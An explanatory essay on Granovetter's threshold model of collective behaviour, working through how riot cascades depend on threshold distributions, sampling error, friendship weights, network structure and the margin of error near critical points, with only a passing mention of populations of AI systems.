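# How precisely must thresholds be known to predict a cascade? Granovetter's model and the measurement of AI dispositions

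## How can one person's threshold decide whether a crowd riots?

A threshold model describes how people decide whether to join in something when the decision depends on how many others have already joined. Riots are the usual example, but the model also applies to strikes, the spread of a new technology and people leaving a dull lecture. Few people want to go first, and each person who goes makes it easier for the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the model its standard form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In the paper's best-known example, replacing one person in a crowd of 100 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. If most crowds were this sensitive to one person, nobody could predict a riot without knowing the crowd's members almost perfectly, and the same would hold for a population of AI systems that react to one another's behaviour. But the arithmetic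 of the example suggests that most crowds need not be this sensitive.

A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must have joined before that person joins. An *instigator* has a threshold of zero and acts even if nobody else does. A *cascade* is a sequence in which each new participant brings in others. The decision must be yes-or-no, and in the basic model nobody leaves after joining.

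Granovetter thought of a person's threshold as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. In a riot the main drawback is the risk of arrest, which shrinks as the number of rioters grows, so a person with a reputation to protect might wait for 80 others where a more reckless neighbour waits for three. Someone who would never join has a threshold higher than the crowd can reach. A threshold is therefore a disposition, meaning what a person would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

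### From neighbourhoods to riots

Granovetter took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had applied it to people leaving a neighbourhood. Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) gives each resident a limit, which is the highest ratio of the other race to their own that they would accept before moving out. In one example, 100 white people and 50 Black people might live in an area. The most tolerant white person accepts being outnumbered two to one, the median one accepts equal numbers, and the least tolerant accepts no Black neighbours. Black people's limits follow the same pattern.

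Many mixtures of white and Black residents would satisfy everyone in them (25 of each, for instance), but none of them lasts. These mixtures attract newcomers, and eventually one group outnumbers the other. The least tolerant members of the smaller group then leave, which makes the ratio more uneven. The next least tolerant leave next, and this continues until the area is all white or all Black.

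Schelling then noticed that the same limits could equally belong to people who like mixed neighbourhoods and only object to being a very small minority. The mathematics and the segregated result would be the same, so someone looking at the finished neighbourhood could not tell which kind of people had produced it.

Granovetter wanted to make this point about collective behaviour in general. Sociologists at the time tended to explain a riot by shared norms. If most of a group rioted, they inferred that most of its members had come to think rioting acceptable. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature, observes that Schelling's general treatment looked for the levels of participation that could sustain themselves, whereas Granovetter asked which level a group reaches when nobody is participating at the start. Starting with no participants brings out the sudden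 jumps.

### The crowd of 100

Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to one with threshold 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. That makes one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows by one person at a time until the person with threshold 99 sees 99 others rioting and joins, so that all 100 people riot.

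If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. The riot ends with one rioter, although the swap raised the crowd's average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Granovetter imagined how newspapers would report the two outcomes. They would blame the full riot on "a crowd of radicals", and the single broken window on "a demented troublemaker" with "solid citizens" looking on. Both reports would be wrong about the people, since 99 of the 100 are the same on both occasions. He therefore warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

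The outcome reveals little about individual thresholds. An onlooker who sees the riot stop at one person learns that there was one instigator and that everybody else's threshold was at least 2. The onlooker cannot tell whether the other 99 were close to joining or far from it. The final count of a full riot is even less informative about individuals, because a crowd of 100 instigators would produce the same count.

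A person can also have a low threshold for joining an act without approving of it. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys in the 1960s. Most of the boys did not think stealing cars was right and did not especially want to do it, but none of them could admit this without losing face, so once a few had started, the rest went along. Someone who had surveyed their norms would have predicted fewer thefts than took place.

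### The rule for any crowd

After the swap, a gap in the sequence of thresholds stopped the riot. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the rule for which gaps stop a cascade in a crowd of any size N. A cascade reaches everyone only if, for every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have thresholds of at most L. If the condition fails, the cascade stops at the lowest L where it fails.

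Suppose L people have joined so far. All of them have thresholds of at most L, or they would not have joined. The riot can grow only if at least one more person has a threshold of at most L, so the crowd must contain at least L + 1 such people. When L = 1, that means two people with thresholds of at most 1. After the swap, Granovetter's crowd has only one, so the riot stops at one person.

The rule also shows that where the gap falls matters as much as whether there is one. If one person's threshold in the 0-to-99 crowd is raised from k to anything higher, the riot stops at k people. Half the crowd riots if that person's threshold was 50, and nobody does if the person was the instigator, whose threshold was 0. Lowering someone's threshold never makes the riot smaller. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) gives a similar contrast between two groups of ten, one in which everyone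 joins and another in which the cascade stops at five.

A crowd's average threshold is a poor guide to whether it will riot. Macy and Evtushenko describe a crowd in which everyone has threshold 1. The rule fails at L = 0 because nobody is willing to start, so this crowd never riots. The 0-to-99 crowd has a much higher average threshold, yet everyone in it riots. The physicist José Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, describes the same rule as a queue. People line up behind the instigator in order of threshold. The first recruit must be willing to join one person, the second must be willing to join two, and so on. If nobody can fill one of the early places, the riot stops there, even if the crowd contains many fairly willing people.

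### Large populations and the 45-degree line

With large populations it is easier to work with shares than with heads. Write F(x) for the share of the population whose threshold is at most x. This function is the *threshold distribution*. Write r(t) for the share that has joined by round t. In the next round the participants will be exactly those people whose thresholds are at most r(t), so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

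The cascade starts at r(0) = 0, and each round applies F to the current level of participation. It ends when F(r) = r, because then nobody else joins. This level of participation is an *equilibrium*.

A cascade that starts from nobody always ends at a fixed point of F, where F(x) = x. F never decreases as x increases, so participation cannot fall from one round to the next. In a crowd of n people, as the lecture notes *Threshold Models* (2009) point out, each round before the end must add at least one person, so the cascade ends within n rounds.

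Granovetter solved the equation with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of people who have joined, and the vertical axis shows F, the share willing to participate at that level. The two shares are equal along the 45-degree line. Wherever the curve F lies above this line, more people are willing than have joined, so participation grows. Each round of a cascade starts at the current level on the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve there is the next round's participation. Moving straight across from the curve to the 45-degree line turns that height into the next position on the horizontal axis. The steps shorten as the curve closes in on the line, and the cascade stops where the two first meet.

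There may be other equilibria at higher levels of participation, which a cascade starting from zero never reaches. The lecture notes give the example of a group of ten with thresholds 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, plus one person who will never take part. This group has equilibria at 0, 4 and 9. It has no instigator, so if the process starts at zero, nobody joins. But if the ten people expect five participants, seven turn up, and in later rounds eight and then nine. If they expect three, only two turn up, then one, then none (in the notes, unlike the basic model, people can also drop out). One person more or less than the equilibrium of 4 is therefore enough to move the group to 9 or 0. The outcome depends on where the process begins as well as on the thresholds, and Granovetter's convention is that it begins at zero.

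For the 0-to-99 crowd of 100 people, F is a staircase that stands exactly one person (1%) above the 45-degree line at every level from 0 to 99 rioters. The swap lowers the staircase by one person at a single level, where it now touches the line. In a bigger crowd with the same even spread of thresholds, one person is a smaller share of the total, so the curve runs closer to the line, and in the limit it lies on the line. Fontanari (2026) notes in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* that every level of participation is then an equilibrium, so the riot stays at whatever size it starts.

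### Why the example is extreme

In the 0-to-99 crowd, every step depends on exactly one person. When 37 people are rioting, only the person with a threshold of 37 will join next, and if that person has stayed at home, the riot stops growing. Nobody else can fill the gap at any step, so the riot is extremely fragile. Macy and Evtushenko call such an even spread of thresholds "empirically implausible".

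Granovetter knew that the full riot was easily disrupted. He reports computer simulations in which people give friends more weight than strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 would normally hold back. But if 20 of the crowd are friends, 15 of them are rioting, and each friend counts double, the crowd seems to be 52.5% rioters and the person joins. Such weights can just as easily make a riot look smaller than it is. Under most of the settings he tried, the most common result in the 0-to-99 crowd was a single rioter instead of 100. Results for the crowd with no one at threshold 1 hardly changed, and its riots rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

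A crowd of 100 could instead have two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. The table compares this paired crowd with Granovetter's crowd before and after the swap. The last three columns give the number of people with thresholds of at most L.

| Already rioting (L) | Needed to continue | 0-to-99 crowd | After the swap | Paired crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 4 |
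| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The paired crowd riots in six rounds, with 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and then 100 participants, while the 0-to-99 crowd needs 100 rounds. If somebody with a threshold of 99 replaces one of the paired crowd's two instigators, the numbers become 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 99 and 100, so the riot takes two rounds longer but still reaches everyone. No other single replacement stops the riot early. Even if one person refuses to join under any circumstances, the other 99 still riot. Preventing the riot would require replacing both instigators.

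The paired crowd is more willing on average, with a mean threshold of 24.5 against 49.5, but a crowd needs much less extra willingness than that to become robust. If the person with threshold 99 in the 0-to-99 crowd becomes a second instigator, the average falls by about one, to 48.51. Every level from 0 to 98 then has one more willing person than it needs, so again, replacing any one person can keep only that person out of the riot. Other distributions can be as fragile as an even spread, since Granovetter found a comparable jump with bell-shaped thresholds, and a crowd that assembles at random may lack somebody it needs. But in a crowd with known thresholds, one spare person at each step is enough to prevent any one individual from stopping the riot.

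## If the distribution is known exactly, is the outcome known?

No forecaster knows the threshold of every person in a particular square. At best, they might know the threshold distribution F for the city those people come from. Even knowing F exactly can leave the outcome very uncertain. A crowd is a random sample of the city's people, so its thresholds will not match F exactly. The rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)) also assumes that everyone reacts to the crowd as a whole, but in practice people pay more attention to their friends or can see only the few people near them.

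### Crowds that gather at random

Granovetter showed how much the selection matters by imagining a city in which 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. Each crowd that gathers is a random sample of 100 people from the city. A crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly would be the 0-to-99 crowd, and everyone in it would riot.

Very few crowds have exactly the same distribution of thresholds as the city. Each person has a 1% chance of being an instigator, so a crowd of 100 contains no instigator with probability 0.99^100, or about .37, and in that case nobody riots. With probability .14, the crowd contains exactly one instigator and nobody with threshold 1, so the instigator riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none. Extending the calculation to larger riots shows that about three-quarters of crowds produce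 fewer than ten rioters.

Statisticians call the difference between a group and the population it came from *sampling error*. Granovetter pointed out that it could mislead anyone comparing places or dates. One city may have a large riot while another with the same distribution has none, and an investigator who searches the cities' housing or policing for the cause will be looking for one that does not exist. He suspected that family planning programmes posed the same puzzle, since a programme could succeed in one village and fail in another with nearly identical average preferences.

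Granovetter also used the idea to reinterpret the sociologist Seymour Spilerman's finding that the size of an American city's Black population was by far the best predictor of how many racial disorders it had from 1961 to 1968. He suggested that larger communities might have more incidents at which a crowd gathers. Suppose each crowd has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. A town with one incident then has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, but a city with ten incidents has only a 35% chance, even if their thresholds are identical.

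### Counting the crowds in which everyone riots

The chance that all 100 people riot is about 2.7%. This figure comes from a counting problem about parked cars.

A one-way street has 100 parking spaces, and 100 drivers each have a favourite. Each driver parks in their favourite space if it is free, and otherwise in the next free one further along. Some combinations of favourites leave a driver at the end of the street with nowhere to park. Mathematicians call a combination that lets everyone park a *parking function*.

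Everyone can park only if at least one driver prefers the first space, at least two prefer one of the first two, and so on down the street. If too few drivers want the early spaces, one of those spaces stays empty and a driver reaches the end of the street without parking. The same rule determines whether everyone riots, with preferred spaces in place of thresholds. A threshold of 0 corresponds to preferring the first space, a threshold of 1 to preferring the second, and so on, so each crowd that riots in full corresponds to one parking function.

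We can count the parking functions for n drivers by adding one more space and bending the street into a circle. Drivers can now keep going round until they find a gap, so everyone parks and exactly one of the n + 1 spaces stays empty. There are (n + 1)^n combinations of favourites on the circle. All the spaces are alike, so each stays empty in 1/(n + 1) of the combinations. The combinations that leave the extra space empty are the ones that would also have worked on the original street, so there are (n + 1)^(n − 1) parking functions.

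The original street has n^n possible combinations of favourites, so the chance of a full riot is (n + 1)^(n − 1) / n^n. For two people this is 3/4, because the riot fails only if both have threshold 1. For 100 people it is 101^99 / 100^100, or about 2.7%. In large crowds the chance is close to e/n, where e is about 2.718, so for 1,000 people it is less than 0.3%. The riot of 100 that F gives for this city is therefore rare, and the most likely outcome is no riot.

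### A crowd with one guaranteed instigator

Granovetter's calculation covers one distribution and the smallest riots. In June 2026, Fontanari published an exact solution for any distribution and any size of riot, with a slightly different crowd. One person is certain to be an instigator, and the other N − 1 have thresholds drawn at random from F. The probability that the cascade stops with exactly k participants, including the instigator, is

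P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k).

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 recruits from the N − 1 people available. Q(k) is the probability that a particular group of recruits can join one after another without a gap. The last factor is the probability that all N − k remaining people have thresholds above k/N, so that k participants are too few to recruit them. The thresholds are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

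Q(k) is the hard part to calculate. For a riot of two, the single recruit must be willing to join one person, so Q(2) = F(1/N). For larger groups, Fontanari starts from 1 and subtracts the probability that recruitment stops at each earlier size, so each value of Q is calculated from the ones before it. The method is mathematically exact, but rounding errors make it unusable on a computer once the population exceeds about 100, so he simulated the larger populations.

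When each recruit's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, we can find Q(k) by counting parking functions instead of using the recursion. In a riot of three, the two recruits can have thresholds 1 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1, three of the N² possible pairs. These are the parking functions for two cars, with each number raised by one because the instigator is already there. In general, Q(k) = k^(k − 2) / N^(k − 1).

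For a population of 100, the formula gives a 37% probability that the instigator riots alone and a 1% probability that everyone joins. The average share of the population that riots is 12.2%, close to the approximation √(π/2N), which gives 12.5% for N = 100. More than half of these riots stop at one or two people, and a few large ones pull the average up.

The table sets this crowd beside Granovetter's.

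| Outcome | 100 people at random | One instigator and 99 people at random |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody riots | 37% | Impossible |
| Exactly one person riots | 14% | 37% |
| All 100 riot | 2.7% | 1% |
| Average number of rioters | 12.2 | 12.2 |

Fontanari's crowd is guaranteed an instigator, yet a full riot is less likely in it than in Granovetter's. Granovetter's crowd can have several instigators, and even a member with the highest possible threshold, 99, will join if everyone else does. In Fontanari's crowd, nobody else can be an instigator, and each of the other 99 members has a 1% chance of having a threshold of 100, which can never be met because each person has only 99 others to count. The two effects cancel in the average.

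As the population grows, the average number of participants rises but their share falls. With 10,000 people it is about 125 rioters, or 1.25%.

### How quickly chance fades in larger populations

Uniform thresholds are a borderline case, and most populations will be either more willing or less willing. Fontanari therefore studied distributions of the form F(x) = x^α, where the *shape parameter* α sets how common low thresholds are. When α = 1, the thresholds are uniform, and 1% of people have thresholds of 1% or less. That figure is 10% when α = 0.5 and 0.01% when α = 2.

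In an infinitely large population, the outcome depends only on whether α is above or below 1. If α is below 1, F lies above the 45-degree line and even a tiny disturbance spreads to everyone. If α is above 1, F lies below the line and the disturbance dies out. A setting at which the predicted outcome jumps like this is called a *critical point*.

In a finite population, there is a range of α around the critical point where either outcome is possible. Fontanari simulated populations of 8,000 to 64,000, with 100,000 random draws of the thresholds for each setting, and found that this range shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so making the population 100 times larger makes the range only ten times narrower.

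The square root comes from sampling error. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 lowers F by at most 3.5 percentage points, with the largest drop at thresholds of about 39%. In a random crowd of 100, the share of people with thresholds below that level typically differs from the city's by about five points, which is enough to offset the drop. In a crowd of 10,000, the typical difference is half a point, so chance will rarely offset it.

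This result is about large cascades. A single instigator can fail at the first step even when α is well below 1. In a population of 10,000 with α = 0.9, an average of 2.5 people are willing to join one rioter, but there is about an 8% chance that nobody is, although the infinite-population rule predicts that everyone will join.

In November 2026 Fontanari corrected the June paper's rate function, which describes how fast the probability of a cascade of a given size shrinks as the population grows. For large groups, the June paper had treated Q(k) as the probability that all the recruits have thresholds of at most k/N, omitting the requirement that their thresholds be spread out so that somebody is ready to join at every step. With uniform thresholds, this requirement only lowers the probability to about e/n for n recruits. In a more reluctant population, it can make a large cascade exponentially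 less likely. When α = 2, the corrected formula implies that each person added to a large population cuts the probability of everyone joining by about a quarter, an exponential decline absent from the June approximation.

With the correction, large cascades are rarer than the June paper implied when α is above 1. But their probability still depends on N(α − 1)² on both sides of the critical point, so the range of α over which the outcome is uncertain still narrows in proportion to 1/√N.

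The November paper also finds that if one of these improbable large riots breaks out in a population with α above 1, the most likely reason is that the rioters' thresholds happen to be spread almost evenly, with barely enough people for each step, much like those of Granovetter's 0-to-99 crowd. An observer who took the rioters as typical of the city would badly overestimate how riot-prone it is.

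A second correction concerns populations with a minority whose thresholds are close to 100%. Fontanari describes these populations with another parameter, β, which is below 1 when such people are common. For β = 1/2 and α = 1, his June simulations gave an average cascade size of 1.20 people. The correct average is 2, which he credits to a comment by the mathematician Zeraoulia. In a large population of this kind, each participant recruits β others on average, and each of those recruits β more. The average total is therefore 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β).

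In these populations, the effect of chance shrinks even more slowly as N grows. The range of α over which the outcome is uncertain is proportional to 1/ln N, so halving it requires squaring the population, for example by increasing it from 10,000 people to 100 million.

### When many people start at once

A movement that begins with a sizeable group depends much less on one or two early recruits. In August 2026, Ishikawa and Fontanari studied populations in which a fixed share of people are instigators and the rest have thresholds distributed symmetrically around a peak at 50%. In an infinitely large population, the cascade stops at or below 25% participation if instigators make up less than one-ninth (11.1%) of the population. If they make up more, everyone joins.

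If 5% of a population of 10,000 are instigators, F gives a final participation of 6.0%, or about 598 people. The paper's formula puts the random variation around that figure at about 14 people either way. In this case, knowing the distribution is practically the same as knowing the outcome, and the typical error in the share shrinks as 1/√N.

When the share of instigators is exactly one-ninth, however, the probability that everyone joins approaches one half as the population grows, and the cascades that fall short stop near 25%. Two populations of many millions could have the same distribution and the same share of instigators, yet everyone might join in one while the cascade stops near 25% in the other. A larger population narrows the range of instigator shares for which this happens (again as 1/√N), but the outcome at one-ninth itself remains uncertain at any population size.

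The chance of a full cascade also approaches even odds very slowly as the population grows. In finite populations the cascade stalls more often than it succeeds, because a local shortage of willing people anywhere near the 25% level is enough to stop it. Even with ten million people, Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations differed visibly from the limiting formula, so a forecaster who relied on that formula for a city would be too confident of a full cascade.

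### Friends and strangers

In all these calculations, the outcome is certain once the thresholds of the people present are known. That stops being true if people care who the other participants are.

Granovetter's friendship simulations kept the thresholds fixed and changed only the friendships, which were drawn at random for each run. People gave extra weight to what their friends did. The same 100 people could therefore produce riots of many different final sizes. The crowd that would all have rioted without the friendship effect usually ended with one rioter. In the crowd that would have had a single rioter anyway, the riot barely grew. Requiring friendships to be mutual made little difference.

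Granovetter was surprised to find that, in the crowd that normally stops at one rioter, friendships changed the outcome most when people knew about a quarter of the others. He could not explain why. The reason may be that someone with more friends is more likely to know the instigator, but the instigator is then a smaller share of the total weight, because the other friends also get extra weight. Suppose that friends count three times as much as strangers, and that a person with a threshold of 2% has f friends, including the instigator. When only the instigator is rioting, that person perceives a share of 3/(100 + 2f), which reaches 2% only if the person has 25 friends or fewer. This cut-off changes with the weight given to friends, so this can be only part of the explanation.

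He concluded that friendships may hardly matter when an equilibrium is stable, but can outweigh people's own preferences when it is not.

### Watching only the neighbours

In Granovetter's simulations, strangers still had some influence. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts placed people in a sparse random network where each person reacts only to their neighbours, the people they are directly linked to. A threshold is now a share of a person's neighbours, so someone with four neighbours and a threshold of 25% will join as soon as one of them does.

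The number of neighbours can therefore decide the outcome without any change in F, even if everyone has the same threshold. Suppose one instigator acts among people whose thresholds are all 25%. If everyone has four neighbours, one participant is enough to meet each neighbour's threshold, and the cascade spreads to everyone connected to the instigator, directly or through others. If everyone has five neighbours, one participant is only 20% of a person's neighbours, so nobody joins the instigator.

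*Local cascades induced global contagion* describes the three kinds of people in Watts's model. Innovators, also called instigators, have a threshold of zero. Vulnerable people join after one neighbour does, so a vulnerable person with k neighbours has a threshold of at most 1/k. Stable people need more than one neighbour to join first. A small disturbance can become a large cascade only if enough vulnerable people are linked to one another.

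This limits large cascades to a middle range of connectedness, often called the cascade window. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* describes its two ends. At the lower end, an average of about one neighbour per person, the network breaks into fragments and a cascade cannot spread far. At the upper end, which depends on the thresholds, people have so many inactive neighbours that a single active one cannot persuade them.

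Even inside the window, most disturbances may not spread far. Watts (2000), in *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures*, identified conditions under which very large cascades can occur, but very rarely, and argued that they may be hard to anticipate in practice. An instigator surrounded by stable people will not start a cascade, but another in the same network may be linked to the large group of vulnerable people and set off nearly everyone. A forecaster would therefore need to know the instigator's position in the network as well as the thresholds.

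Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, examined how the thresholds and the network combine. They start from the average number of new recruits that each recruit brings in early on, which they call κ (kappa). If p(k) is the share of people with k neighbours and z is the average number of neighbours, then

κ = (1/z) × the sum over k of k(k − 1) × p(k) × F(1/k).

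This comes from following a random link to the person at its end. People with many neighbours are at the end of more links, so the chance of reaching someone with k neighbours is k × p(k)/z. That person is vulnerable with probability F(1/k), and if they join, they can pass the behaviour on to their other k − 1 neighbours. A large cascade can start from a single person only if κ exceeds 1.

The condition shows that a large cascade is possible, but not how likely it is or how far it will spread. It assumes that few of a person's neighbours are linked to one another and that a person's threshold is unrelated to how many neighbours they have. Real friendship networks often violate the first assumption, since people's friends tend to know each other.

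Extra links give each recruit more people to influence, but they also make each person harder to persuade. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal found that in highly connected networks, which effect is stronger depends on how common thresholds near zero are. If everyone has k neighbours and F(x) = x^α, κ is (k − 1)/k^α. With α = 0.5, going from four neighbours to 100 raises κ from 1.5 to 9.9, so more links help the cascade. With α = 2, the same change lowers κ from 0.19 to 0.01.

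The critical point is α = 1, as in Fontanari's fully connected population. With uniform thresholds and k neighbours per person, κ is 1 − 1/k, so adding links brings the population closer to the critical point but never past it. Granovetter's example, in which everyone watches everyone else, is the extreme case.

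## When does a small error in the distribution change the outcome?

In a population of millions with many instigators, sampling error rarely matters, so a forecaster can treat the rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)) as practically exact. The forecaster's estimate of F will still be slightly wrong. Usually this makes the forecast slightly wrong too, by an amount that a short formula gives. But near a critical point, an equally small error in F can make the forecast wrong by almost the whole population.

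### Small errors and small shifts

Suppose the forecaster's curve crosses the 45-degree line at r, so the forecast is r. The true curve is higher by a small amount e, and the true outcome is r + d. Since the outcome is an equilibrium of the true curve,

r + d = F(r + d) + e.

Over a short distance, F rises by about f(r) × d, where f(r) is the slope of F at r. Replacing F(r + d) with r + f(r) × d gives

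d = e / (1 − f(r)).

The slope measures how many people have thresholds just above the current level. If 100 extra people join where the slope is 0.9, they bring in about 90 more. Those 90 bring in 81, and so on, until the total is about 1,000, or ten times the original number. The formula applies only to a stable equilibrium, where the slope is below 1, so each group of newcomers is smaller than the last.

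With a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.1 percentage points in F shifts the outcome by 0.125 points. With a slope of 0.9 the shift is 1 point, and with a slope of 0.99 it is 10 points. The last figure is rough, because the slope is unlikely to stay at 0.99 over a shift that large.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found the same factor, 1/(1 − f), when they calculated how far random sampling shifts an outcome. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, found a similar factor for imitation. He treats Granovetter's model as a special case of a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which imitation multiplies the effect of any change in people's incentives. The size of the multiplied effect varies widely. When each participant brings in 0.9 others on average, most chains of recruitment end after a few people, but some reach a hundred or more.

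### When the curve touches the line

The formula fails when the slope reaches 1, because it then divides by zero. To see what happens then, suppose the curve crosses below the 45-degree line at a low level of participation, runs just below it for a while, and then crosses back above it. The cascade stops at the first crossing, because between the two crossings too few people are willing to join to keep it going.

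As F rises, the two crossings move closer together until they merge into a single point, where the curve only touches the line. If F rises any further, the curve no longer meets the line there, and the cascade continues to the next crossing, which may be close to 100%. The distribution at which the curve just touches the line is therefore a critical point.

Granovetter found such a jump with normally distributed (bell-shaped) thresholds. He fixed the mean threshold at 25% and varied the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A wider spread produces more instigators, because anyone with a threshold below zero counts as one. As the standard deviation grows, final participation rises gradually to about 6%, then jumps to nearly 100% at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

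We can calculate the critical value from two conditions. At the point of contact, the curve and the line have the same height, so F(r) = r. They also have the same slope, so f(r) = 1. Let σ be the standard deviation, and let z = (r − 25)/σ be the distance of r from the mean in standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z, the two conditions become

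100 × Φ(z) = 25 + σz

100 × φ(z) / σ = 1.

The second condition gives σ = 100 × φ(z). Substituting this into the first leaves an equation with one unknown:

Φ(z) − z × φ(z) = 0.25.

Its only solution is z ≈ −1.538, so σ is about 12.22 and the curve touches the line at r ≈ 6.2%.

With a standard deviation of 12.0, the cascade stops at about 4% of people. With 12.4, almost everyone joins. Yet the two populations are nearly identical. Instigators make up 1.9% of the first and 2.2% of the second. If 6% of people were rioting, 5.7% would be willing to riot in the first population and 6.3% in the second.

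Granovetter wrote that the mathematics of this jump "has no substantive companion", meaning that he could see no obvious sociological reason for it. The first population, with a standard deviation of 12.0, gets stuck at 4.0% participation because the curve runs below the line from there to 8.6%. If some outside event pushed participation past 8.6%, the riot would grow to nearly 100% by itself.

### The margin

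The *margin* is the distance from the threshold distribution to the nearest one that would give a different outcome. Only a jump to another equilibrium counts as a different outcome, because the formula above covers small shifts.

If F predicts that a cascade will stop early, the margin is the largest amount by which the curve falls below the line beyond the stopping point. With a standard deviation of 12.0, this is 0.34 percentage points, at 6.40% participation, where 6.06% of people are willing to join. If F predicts that the cascade will continue, the margin is the smallest amount by which the curve exceeds the line as participation rises. With a standard deviation of 12.4, this is 0.27 points, at about 6% participation.

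| Standard deviation | Final participation | Slope at that level | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| 12.0 | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 12.4 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | 0.27 |
| 15 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | 4.1 |

An error in F will not make the forecast jump if the error is smaller than the margin at every level of participation.

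To predict that a cascade will stop, a forecaster needs to be accurate at only one level of participation. Suppose the forecaster is sure that fewer than 6.4% of people would join a riot of 6.4%. The share willing to join, F, never decreases as participation rises, so it must also be below 6.4% at every lower level, and a riot that starts below 6.4% can't grow past it. Predicting that everyone will join is harder, because the share willing to join must exceed current participation at every level until everyone has joined.

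The test is conservative, because an error larger than the margin may not change the outcome. The error might occur where the curve is far from the line, or it might move the curve further from the line.

If the true curve is 0.1 points above the curve for a standard deviation of 12.0, the outcome is 4.4%, as the sensitivity formula predicts. At 0.3 points above, the outcome is 5.6%, while the formula predicts 5.1%. At 0.35 points above, nearly everyone joins, but the formula still predicts only a small increase.

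The formula can be even more misleading when the forecast is that everyone will join. With a standard deviation of 12.4, the slope at the final equilibrium is almost zero, so the formula gives only a small effect for errors in F. But it applies only near 100% participation, and the cascade is most likely to fail at about 6%. A forecaster therefore has to check the margin as well as the slope.

Because the line is at 45 degrees, the margin also shows how far everyone's threshold could move in the same direction before the outcome jumps. In the population with a standard deviation of 12.0, lowering every threshold by 0.35 points would reduce the mean from 25% to 24.65%, and nearly everyone would riot.

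### When crude knowledge is enough

Other populations have much wider margins, such as Ishikawa and Fontanari's symmetric population with 5% instigators, where the cascade stops at 6.0%. At 23% participation, the curve is 5.2 points below the line, about 15 times the margin in Granovetter's population with a standard deviation of 12.0. The slope at the equilibrium is only 0.32, so a one-point error in F shifts the outcome by about 1.5 points.

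When a quarter of the population are instigators, everyone joins and the margin is 11 points. Suppose a forecaster estimated this distribution, but the true F was ten points lower at every level. The forecaster would predict that 100% join when only 86% would, but would be right that a large majority joins.

The same family also includes fragile populations. When 10% are instigators, the cascade stops at 16.7%, but the margin is only 0.9 points. The margin falls to zero when 11.1% are instigators.

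Without any instigators, nobody joins, and the margin is 9.6 points. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (Dodds, 2017) describes a similar population, in which few people are very easy or very hard to persuade. A cascade in that population dies out unless something from outside, such as advertising, first lifts participation past a second crossing. In the symmetric population, that crossing is at 50%. A forecaster who knew a campaign would reach about 10% of people could be confident it would fail, even with a rough estimate of F.

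### How rare are critical populations?

There is an argument that near-critical populations should be rare. At a critical point, the curve must meet the line with a slope of exactly 1. Many curves meet the line somewhere, but it would be a coincidence for the slope there to be exactly 1.

When thresholds are normally distributed, we can map populations by the mean and standard deviation of their thresholds. The critical populations form a thin line across this map. The critical standard deviation is 9.1 when the mean is 20%, 15.7 when it is 30%, and 24.1 when it is 40%. Macy and Evtushenko produced such a map by simulation, and the critical region appeared as a border between failed and successful cascades.

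Suppose a forecaster knows that the mean is 25% and considers every standard deviation from 5 to 20 equally likely. The margin is below one point only between about 11.6 and 12.9, which is 9% of that range. It is below half a point over about half as much of the range. The exact percentages depend on the range chosen, but more accurate measurement always leaves the outcome in doubt for fewer populations.

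In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) make a common criticism of the model, that plausible threshold distributions usually predict that either nobody or everybody will act. They consider a standard deviation of 12.2 unusually large for a mean of 25%, because it makes the distribution rather flat. With a more moderate spread and few instigators, almost nobody joins.

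They see this as a flaw, because real movements often involve only part of a population. But it helps a forecaster, because if most plausible distributions are far from the border, even a rough estimate should show which side a population is on.

Their remedy is to divide the population into people who will certainly act, people who will never act, and people whose decision depends on others. If A is the share certain to act and C is the share who might, the rule becomes

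r(t+1) = A + C × F(r(t)),

where F now describes only the thresholds of the undecided. Participation must end up between A and A + C, so partial outcomes become normal.

But this does not remove the jumps. Suppose half the population is undecided, with normally distributed thresholds that have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The two tangency conditions then give a critical point when 5.1% of the population is certain to act. The cascade stops at about 13% participation just below that point and reaches about 55% just above it.

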